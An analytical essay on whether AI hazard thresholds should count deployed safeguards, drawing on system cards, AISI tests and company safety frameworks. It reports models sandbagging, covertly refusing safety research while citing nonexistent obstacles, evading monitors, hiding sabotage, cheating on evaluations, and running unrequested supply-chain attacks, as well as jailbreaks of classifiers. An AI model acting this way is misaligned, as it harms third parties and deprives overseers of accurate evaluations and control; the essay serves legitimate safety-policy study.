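# Whether AI hazard thresholds should leave out the safeguards developers plan to deploy

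## What a hazard threshold is and where safeguards enter

A hazard threshold is a level of danger at which an AI system becomes subject to duties or restrictions. It may be set in a company's own rules or in legislation for a whole industry. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, also put safeguards around those models, such as filters and access limits, to reduce the chance that a dangerous capability causes harm. Anyone who drafts a threshold therefore has to choose whether to measure the model alone or together with its safeguards. The choice gets harder when a developer wants credit for safeguards that it has promised but not yet put in place.

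A June 2026 release shows how far apart the two measurements can be. According to the *System Card* (2026) that the AI developer Anthropic published with the release, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are one trained model in two configurations. Fable 5 has extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and went on general release, while Mythos 5 lacks them and went only to a few vetted partners. Anthropic tested the model with safeguards off on ExploitBench, where it has to write working attacks on vulnerable builds of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, using 41 real vulnerabilities. In more than half of the 41 environments it reached full code execution, meaning an attacker could run any program on the target. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the test, after an average of 27 of a possible 300 turns. On most interfaces a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus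 4.8, so a Fable 5 user who asks for an exploit gets roughly what Opus 4.8 could already provide.

Whether a rule for dangerous models applies to Fable 5 depends partly on whether the rule takes safeguards into account. A rule based on what the trained model can do would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same, because the two have the same parameters. A rule based on the danger that remains after filtering could easily cover Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. The level of the threshold also matters. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its own two tiers of cyber risk, so even a rule that ignores filters might not cover it if the threshold is high.

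### Hazard, risk and inherent capability

Safety engineers distinguished hazards from risks well before language models existed. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards (usually called Guide 51), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, defines hazard in the same words. Putting a tank of chlorine behind a locked door lowers the risk but leaves the hazard unchanged. Guide 51 splits the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting that harm. Most AI safeguards act on one of these three factors.

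Not every standard defines risk this way. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that ISO 31000, a generic standard for managing risk across an organisation, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. They prefer Guide 51 for frontier AI because it focuses on harm to people.

Inherent capability is what a model can do when testers remove its safeguards and try hard to bring out its abilities. It is the nearest thing AI evaluation has to a measure of hazard, though the term doesn't come from Guide 51. The meaning of "safeguards off" can vary between tests. Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Mythos 5 itself, but ran much of its biology testing on a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests.

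Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, and ISO/IEC count only measures that someone has "implemented". An estimate that includes filters developers have yet to build is therefore a forecast of residual risk, and its accuracy depends on the plan.

Some safety measures reduce the hazard itself. ISO/IEC rank inherently safe design above guards and protective devices, and guards above instructions to users, because built-in measures tend to keep working, while even well-designed guards "can fail or be violated". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies this ordering to frontier AI. Its example is a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which comes from its training data. There is too much data for developers to remove all of this knowledge, so they train the model towards human preferences, add further guardrails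 where that training falls short, and then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

If a developer managed to remove the dangerous knowledge from a model, the model would test as less dangerous even with every filter off, and a threshold on inherent capability would reflect the improvement. Refusal training has no such effect, because the capability is still there for anyone who gets past the refusal. So a threshold that leaves out safeguards still counts safety work that removes a capability, and excludes only the measures that restrict access to a capability the model still has.

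### Coverage and release

Arguments about safeguards often conflate two decisions. A coverage threshold determines whether a set of rules applies to a system. A release standard determines whether the developer may release or use a system that the rules cover. These decisions need not be based on the same evidence.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separates a model's hazard level from the safeguards applied to it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, quotes the framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level based on what it could help someone do, and OpenAI then requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model. A good filter therefore helps determine whether OpenAI may deploy the model, but doesn't change its High rating. *FMF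 Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, describes a similar sequence in which the Forum's members set thresholds at which they may pause deployment or further development until sufficient mitigations are in place.

Anthropic handled the biology findings for Mythos 5 in the same way. It treated the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use known chemical or biological weapons, so it applied its stricter protections. It then judged that those protections made the catastrophic risk low, though not negligible, and released the model.

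Anthropic also says that where safeguards already keep the risk low, it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold, because less depends on the answer. That is reasonable for a company deciding on a release. It would suit a regulator less well, since coverage can also determine who has to report, keep records or admit auditors. If safeguards count towards coverage, a good filter exempts the system from the rules altogether. If they count only towards release, the developer can release the system with the same filter but still has those duties. Users might notice no difference, but the choice affects whether anyone outside the company has the authority to check the filter, and what happens if it stops working.

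At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies pledged to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). At those early points, the filters for the finished product may exist only as plans. An early coverage test that gives credit for deployment safeguards will therefore mostly credit safeguards that developers have only promised.

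### Kinds of safeguard and the stages they pass through

Ziosi and colleagues sort mitigations by whether they act on the data, the model, the surrounding system or the wider ecosystem. Refusal training acts on the model by teaching it to decline harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests with single harmful prompts and no filter around the model, Mythos 5 gave a harmless response about 97% of the time.

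Classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones. Fable 5's cyber filter works in two steps. A probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model. The results from both then determine whether the conversation is blocked. The biology safeguards were much broader. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Fable 5 launched with a block on almost all biology queries, because bad actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards on its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, in September 2026.

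Account checks and access limits control who can use which version. Mythos 5, for example, went to vetted partners, with a separate programme for biologists whose work the filters would otherwise block. Developers also monitor for misuse across many conversations, so that they can act against an account or close off a new jailbreak (a way to get a model to answer requests its safeguards are meant to block). The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) notes that classifiers and user monitoring may also be relevant to companies that build products on someone else's model.

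Weight security protects a model's trained parameters from theft, and several other safeguards depend on it. A thief who has the parameters can run the model without classifiers, account checks or monitoring. Anthropic concedes that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters for anyone to run and alter, so it gives up control of those other safeguards from the start.

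Any of these safeguards can be planned, installed, independently tested or legally binding, and a rule that counts safeguards has to specify which of these it means. One planned safeguard is Anthropic's commitment to update its defences quickly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. The classifiers on Fable 5 were already installed at launch.

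Tests of Fable 5's safeguards gave mixed results. Anthropic's automated attacker got the model to complete only 5% of a set of short cyber tasks. A public bounty on a very similar set of filters drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced two successes on individual tasks but no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then attacked the launch version. Anthropic reports that within a few hours the institute's testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about offensive hacking. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of malicious work, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute warned against using those times to measure relative robustness, and its testing was still under way at release. A regulator who wants to credit tested safeguards would have to decide what result is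 good enough, as well as whether a test took place.

A safeguard's legal force is separate from its quality, since a mediocre filter can be legally required while a developer is free to switch off an excellent one. METR quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. This makes a company's commitments legally binding, although the company still writes them.

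The Seoul text has companies weigh how effective "implemented" mitigations are. Like Guide 51, it deals with existing safeguards, and neither document counts planned safeguards when assessing present risk.

### Thresholds on computing power, capability and risk

How much a safeguard can affect a threshold depends on what the threshold measures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes three main kinds of threshold.

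Compute thresholds count the calculations that go into training a model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26. Safeguards don't lower this count, and refusal training slightly raises it. Compute is only a rough measure of danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, and the Frontier Model Forum considers it at best an initial filter, since a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities and include large models with only benign abilities.

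Under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, capability thresholds identify the specific capabilities "at which, absent mitigation measures, models or systems may pose unacceptable levels of ...". The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Capability thresholds are the most common kind in company frameworks; METR found them in nine of the twelve policies it compared in December 2025.

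Read strictly, the phrase "absent mitigation measures" governs where to draw a hazard threshold but not how to test a model against it. Most readers will take it to mean that a filter cannot bring a model back under the threshold, but a developer could define the threshold by unmitigated danger and still test a model that refuses dangerous requests. Microsoft's framework, in the extract that METR reproduces, rates a model "Low" for weapons risk if it "does not respond" to queries about attacks with such weapons. A capable model with good refusal training would fit that description unless the testers removed the refusals first. The testing procedure can therefore let safeguards affect a model's rating, even when the threshold's definition seems to exclude them.

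Risk thresholds set a limit on the estimated likelihood and size of the harm, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Aviation regulators use them, for example as an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A safeguard changes a risk threshold's result directly, and a simple version of the arithmetic makes the mechanism plain:

probability of harm = (chance that someone tries) × (chance that the safeguards fail, given an attempt) × (chance that the model's help then leads to harm)

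Fable 5's filters missed 3 of the 410 ExploitBench attempts, or about 0.7%. If that figure is the middle term, the filters appear to cut the probability of harm more than a hundredfold. But ExploitBench measures hacking ability, and its tasks are not designed to get past a filter. Government testers who were trying to get past the filters made headway within hours, so the true middle term for a skilled attacker is probably much larger, though nobody has a firm number for it. The Frontier Model Forum regards risk thresholds as the most direct link to actual harm, but also as very hard to use for now, because historical data is lacking and unprecedented failures are possible.

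The Seoul commitments use "threshold" both for a limit on danger before safeguards and for a limit on the risk that remains after them. In the text held by ETO AGORA, companies promise to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". That reads much like a capability threshold, with the danger identified first and the safeguards considered afterwards. The UK government announcement adds that companies will not develop or deploy a system at all if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Mitigations can keep a risk below a threshold only if the threshold measures the risk left after mitigation. Each company had to decide which kind of threshold its own framework would use.

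## Testing a model with its safeguards off

To measure inherent capability, testers remove any safeguards that would stop a model from helping, give it the tools a serious attacker would have, and set it dangerous tasks. They compare its results with what people could already do without the model. Then they put the safeguards back and repeat the tests to see how much of that capability outsiders could still use. A hazard threshold that leaves out safeguards depends on the first set of results, so a mistake in getting those results can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

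### Obtaining a model that does not refuse

A developer can switch off classifiers for a test, but refusal training is harder to undo because it changes the model's parameters. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a "pre-mitigation model" as one that refuses nothing and is at least about as capable as the released version on uncontroversial subjects. Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same process, so there may be no earlier version without refusal training, and they have to make a helpful-only model specially. Bowen and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, did this with open-weight Llama 3 models. The altered models refused much less and kept their accuracy on a chemistry knowledge test.

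Companies don't always remove all of a model's refusals before testing it. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues point out that the models still refused persistently. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without saying how often those versions refused. Refusals limit the score a model can get, because a model that refuses a third of the tasks can pass at most two thirds of them, however capable it is.

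A model can also refuse covertly, and a tester who sees only its score cannot tell this from a lack of ability. Inc. Russia, a business outlet, reports that in late August 2026 OpenAI received complaints that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was quietly doing poor work on AI safety research. In OpenAI's follow-up tests, Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in safety-testing scenarios, compared with 16% in scenarios about basic capabilities. When it identified a request as unsafe, it sometimes stopped working without saying so, or cited obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI thinks its training may have accidentally rewarded this behavior, and found no evidence that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities.

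Helpful-only models also need to be kept secure, because they will help anyone who gets hold of them. Bowen and colleagues accept that making such a model outside the usual training process adds a security risk, and they would restrict access to manage it.

### Tools, prompts and computing budgets

Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers try different prompts, connect the model to software tools, and give it enough time and computing power to recover from its mistakes. In one exercise with seven models and 122 runs, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body whose testers attacked Fable 5, switched off the developers' classifiers. It also allowed access to the open internet, because a capable human attacker would have it too. Testing under such realistic conditions has its own risks. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI found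 that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since changed the security of its test environment.

The amount of computing a model is allowed to use can decide the result. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, AISI found that models kept getting further as it let them use more tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), up to 100 million, the most it tried. Evaluators who stop at 10 million tokens will therefore record some failures where the model would have succeeded with more.

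Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test so far, is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A cap of 10 million tokens would have ended that run less than a seventh of the way through.

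### What a failure or a success shows

A failed test shows only that a model did not do the task with those prompts, tools and budget. Before concluding that it can't do the task, a tester has to rule out weak elicitation, leftover refusals and too small a budget. Even experts at AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI treats the results as the models' minimum capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are also a minimum, because it might have got further with better tools or a human steering it.

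A model may also underperform because it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found examples when it tested GPT-6 Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Testers can try to catch sandbagging by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this is becoming less dependable. When OpenAI told models to alter reasoning of about 1,000 tokens in a particular way, Astra managed it 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. OpenAI says this does not mean that Astra routinely deceives users. Still, finding nothing suspicious in the written reasoning is a weaker reason to trust a low score than it was a year ago.

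Successful results also need careful interpretation. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check that a model did the task rather than finding a way around it. In the Zero Energy test, a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so the test is better evidence of what they can do inside a network than of whether they can break in. The network also had no security staff monitoring it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warning that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

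For a hazard threshold, I would put more weight on the ways a test can understate a model's ability. A regulator can check a success by reading the transcript but has much less to examine after a failure, and a developer who wants to stay below the threshold has little reason to try harder to get the model to succeed.

### Comparing the result with a baseline

A model's score means little for public safety until someone compares it with what an attacker could do without that model, for example by using a search engine, existing hacking software or an older model. Researchers call the difference uplift. Zero Energy provides only part of this comparison, because AISI compared the Astra models with GPT-5.6 Sol but did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

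The baseline also rises as freely available models improve. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a rule measures uplift over whatever is freely available, a model could drop below the threshold within a year without becoming any less capable. To keep the threshold constant, a legislator would have to fix the baseline at a date or define the threshold by the task itself.

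### Putting the safeguards back

Once the safeguards are back on, testers check whether the model refuses ordinary harmful requests and then try to get past its defences. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing and used automated attackers to look for new ones.

Capability scores can overstate the harm an attacker could cause, but safeguard tests can understate it because they cover only the attacks that testers tried. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI's first trends report found that testers could bypass the safeguards on every system they examined, although the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. That is real progress, but a determined attacker could easily spend several hours.

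### The case for reporting both measurements

Bowen and colleagues argued in March 2025 that companies should publish results from before and after safeguards, and tested four models to show why: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they estimated the models' underlying knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The questions are related to dangerous knowledge but mild enough that the released models almost never refuse them. To measure refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a separate filter classified as unsafe, and used an automated grader to judge whether each model complied.

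GPT-4o and o1 showed similar knowledge, with 70–75% accuracy, compared with 55% for Claude and 45% for Gemini. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while the other three complied with 10–15%. A threshold of 60% accuracy would cover both OpenAI models. If refusals counted, the threshold might exclude o1 but would still cover GPT-4o, despite their similar knowledge. An 80% threshold, which the researchers also consider, would cover none of the four models.

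The numbers are only illustrative, as Bowen and colleagues say. With 39 requests, a compliance rate of 10–15% is four to six answers. Multiple-choice accuracy is weak evidence of the ability to make a weapon, and a model's response to a plain request doesn't show how well it would resist a jailbreak.

Their survey of company reports found that few developers gave both measurements. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic reported capabilities measured with few refusals, but not how well its safeguards performed, while Google reported only on the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5. Meta publicly described its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which did not make clear which version it had tested. DeepSeek-V3's model card included no safety evaluation. Outside evaluators mostly used the public interface, so they tested models with their safeguards on.

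Bowen and colleagues recommend that companies report results with and without safeguards to approved government bodies, along with tests of how easily someone could get around the safeguards. They also want government agencies to have access to the versions without safeguards, and the public to see at least whether a model has crossed each capability threshold. They argue that testing refusals is useful even when a developer has shown that a model lacks dangerous abilities, because the next model may have those abilities and depend on the same safeguards. That is a good reason to report both sets of results, but it doesn't require both to count towards coverage.

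Practice had improved by 2026, at least at some companies. Anthropic's ExploitBench results for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are close to what Bowen and colleagues asked for, since they cover the same trained model on the same tasks with and without filters. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, first assigns capability levels, including "Critical" for cybersecurity, and then describes the safeguards. It also reports that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse in testing, which led OpenAI to adjust what the models refuse. A capability level and a description of safeguards are less useful than paired scores, because a reader cannot calculate from them how much difference the safeguards make. AISI's tests with safeguards disabled also fill some of the gap in outside testing that the 2025 survey identified.

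### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets that nobody had asked it to attack. The testers gave the model a cybersecurity evaluation to complete and used other language models to simulate everything it interacted with, so no action reached a real system. They switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block this behaviour, to see what the model would attempt without them.

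In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that others rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which was given fewer tests, in none. In some runs Astra invented identities to deceive simulated developers and tried to get malicious code into open-source projects. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra often requested permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated the reply as approval. When AISI stated more explicitly which targets were in scope, the rate fell substantially, though not to zero.

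The 29.2% is the share of simulated runs in which the model went out of bounds and completed an attack. It measures propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, as well as ability. To turn it into a deployment risk, someone would need several other numbers:

expected harmful attacks = (number of real runs like those in the test) × (chance that the model pursues an attack) × (chance that classifiers, sandboxing and monitoring all fail to stop it) × (chance that the attack works on a real target)

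AISI's figure mainly helps estimate the second term. Most people who use Astra never give it a task like the one in the test, and the classifiers would normally be on for those who do. A simulated success also depends on how the simulator responds, so the same attack might fail against real software. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The comparison between models is probably more informative than the absolute figure, though the models may differ in how readily they recognise a simulation.

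The result is still concerning because AISI thinks Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. The test also exposes a gap in capability thresholds, because a helpful-only test measures what a model can do when asked, and the testers did not ask for this attack. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal addresses misuse, not this kind of misalignment.

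### Knowledge removed from the model itself

Safety work that removes a dangerous capability lowers a model's score even when the model is tested with its safeguards off. Developers can try to remove a capability by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, or by unlearning, which means training a finished model further to remove capabilities it already has. It is less clear whether either method changes the underlying model or adds another safeguard that somebody can take away.

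A regulator could decide whether a measure counts as a safeguard by testing whether it can be removed. Testers would take the model's parameters and try to restore the missing ability with a fixed budget of data, computing power and expert time. If they succeeded, the measure would count as a safeguard and the rule would use the restored score. Otherwise, the rule would treat the lower ability as a property of the model. Refusal training counts as a safeguard on this test, and so do classifiers, which the developer can switch off at will. A sensible budget would reflect the resources needed to get the same ability elsewhere, since an attacker gains nothing by repairing a filtered model if getting an unfiltered one takes fewer resources.

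The best result for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which studied language models trained on data from which text on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses had been removed. The filtered models kept their general abilities but did badly on stand-in tests for knowledge relevant to biological threats, even after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. According to EleutherAI's summary of the study, this further training used biorisk papers labelled by experts, so it was a direct attempt to teach the models what they had missed. Earlier methods for making open-weight models resistant to tampering had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

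Filtering looks weaker in specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, out of its training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that researchers partly restored the concerning abilities with further training, and concludes that filtering slows attackers down but doesn't block them. In October 2026 AISI found filtering effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but "not necessarily durable" against further training.

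On this evidence, the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would count as a property of the model, at least up to the budget its researchers tried. The filtering in Evo 2 would count only in part, for whatever ability was still missing after the attempt to restore it. Unlearning would have to pass the same test, and the record of earlier tamper-resistance methods gives little reason to assume it would.

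The test result can become outdated after a model's release. Restoring a biological model's missing capabilities has usually taken time and skill, but AI coding agents may reduce both, so a testing budget that was generous in 2025 could soon be too small. The test should also include the search tools a real attacker would have, because a language model that never learned some piece of biology might still be able to look it up.

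The classification also affects many models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that counts data filtering as a safeguard, found safeguards in 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of other biological AI models. The few biological models with safeguards rarely filter users' requests, and more often rely on filtered training data or on training after the main run. If a rule ignored everything called a safeguard, their developers would get no credit for data filtering with lasting effects. A removability test would allow that credit, but only after the model had been trained and testers had tried to restore what was missing. A promise to filter the data or to make the model unlearn something later would not lower the score.

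## How AI companies' safety frameworks count safeguards

A developer can learn what its model is capable of by testing it with safeguards off. The developer's safety framework, which it writes for itself and can rewrite, sets out what it must do next. OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their thresholds on what a model could do without safeguards, and consider the safeguards when they decide whether to release it. Anthropic does much the same, though it loosened the link between its thresholds and its safeguards in February 2026. Meta and xAI count safeguards in a model's favor when they judge it against the threshold itself.

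### OpenAI's change of method

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, gave each model two scores in every risk category, one before mitigations and one after. Each score was low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that score was high or lower. OpenAI could therefore release a model that scored high in biology before mitigations if it scored medium with its refusals and filters on. If the pre-mitigation score reached high, OpenAI also had to strengthen its protections against theft.

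OpenAI dropped the post-mitigation score in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. In the change log, it describes "re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model" as a flawed approach. It doesn't explain the flaw, but one problem is that the score shows that the safeguards are on and very little about how well they work. A model that refuses every question on a weapons test scores zero, whether its refusals would survive a month of expert attack or ten minutes.

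Version 2 separates the two questions. OpenAI first tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best settings and tools available, and trains it further if it plans to publish the weights. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI records the results in a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has reached "High" or "Critical". In biology and chemistry, High means that the model gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. The fixed date keeps the threshold constant as free models improve.

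OpenAI assesses safeguards in a separate Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. To show that misuse is under control, OpenAI can argue that users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient. Company leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

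OpenAI describes the Safeguards Report as covering "planned safeguards", so a plan can start the review. A plan is not enough to pass it, because a High model must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. Planned safeguards also have no effect on the model's rating.

The separation is less clean in two places. First, the framework covers deployments that might reach a threshold whose risks are not "addressed by an existing Safeguards Report", so OpenAI could cite old safeguards as a reason not to reassess an updated product. This probably matters most for smaller updates, because the framework also covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. Second, OpenAI lists data filtering and unlearning as safeguards but removes only refusals when it tests capability. A model trained on filtered data would therefore score lower on capability, and OpenAI could then cite the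 same filtering again in the Safeguards Report.

If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also reduce the safeguards it requires for its own models, while leaving their ratings unchanged. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the rival.

Version 2 is weakest on how good the safeguards have to be. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approves of the directions for misuse safeguards but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The framework lists useful evidence, such as jailbreak bounties and the time OpenAI takes to patch a known jailbreak, but sets no minimum results. OpenAI sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard as it prepares a deployment, so outsiders cannot know in advance what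 would count as failure.

### GPT-6 Astra, rated Critical and released

GPT-6 Astra tested this arrangement. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had committed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified matching safeguards and security standards. It had also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

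On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published eleven days later, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training and evaluation continued under stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. It does not appear to have published a new version of the framework before the release.

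Whether this amounts to the promised halt depends on when OpenAI decided what a Critical model requires. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) contains the Critical rating, the safeguards a Critical model needs, and the judgement that Astra's safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI may well have set the standard internally some weeks earlier, but outsiders cannot check this because it published the standard and the judgement on the same day.

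The rating looks well founded. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of working browser exploits that Anthropic had used on Mythos 5. OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's published results on the newer flaws come from Daybreak Blue, an access tier for defensive security work, rather than the standard product. The restrictions on the standard product did not lower the rating.

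According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard release of Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, including requests for proof-of-concept exploits. At launch, only a small group of testers could use it for such work. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. It gave no figure for how often all the layers fail together, which is the most important number for estimating residual risk.

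OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not cause harm on its own initiative. It set traps in which a model could attack security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the infrastructure in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But in a later test by the UK AI Security Institute with classifiers off, Astra completed supply-chain attacks that nobody had requested.

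Monitoring is meant to contain such behaviour, but OpenAI reports a regression in this area. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that when testers push Astra to evade the monitors, it can underperform on purpose without detection and can sometimes hide sabotage. These tests are adversarial, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Still, OpenAI counted monitoring as a safeguard when it approved the release, so the residual risk is harder to estimate than the improved refusal rate suggests.

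The break-in at Hugging Face in July shows why the framework has duties that apply before release. OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. But the agents were being evaluated, and production safeguards do little good if they are not running where the model is. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring across much of its internal work. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

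Safeguards can also hinder users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits the limits will block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities.

The 2023 rules might not have stopped Astra, because OpenAI could have deployed it if the version with refusals and filters had scored medium. The main difference in the 2025 rules is that a Critical rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards during development, however good the product's filters are.

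In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Astra has the same rating but went to the general public. One would expect this difference if the rating measures the hazard and the safeguards determine who gets access.

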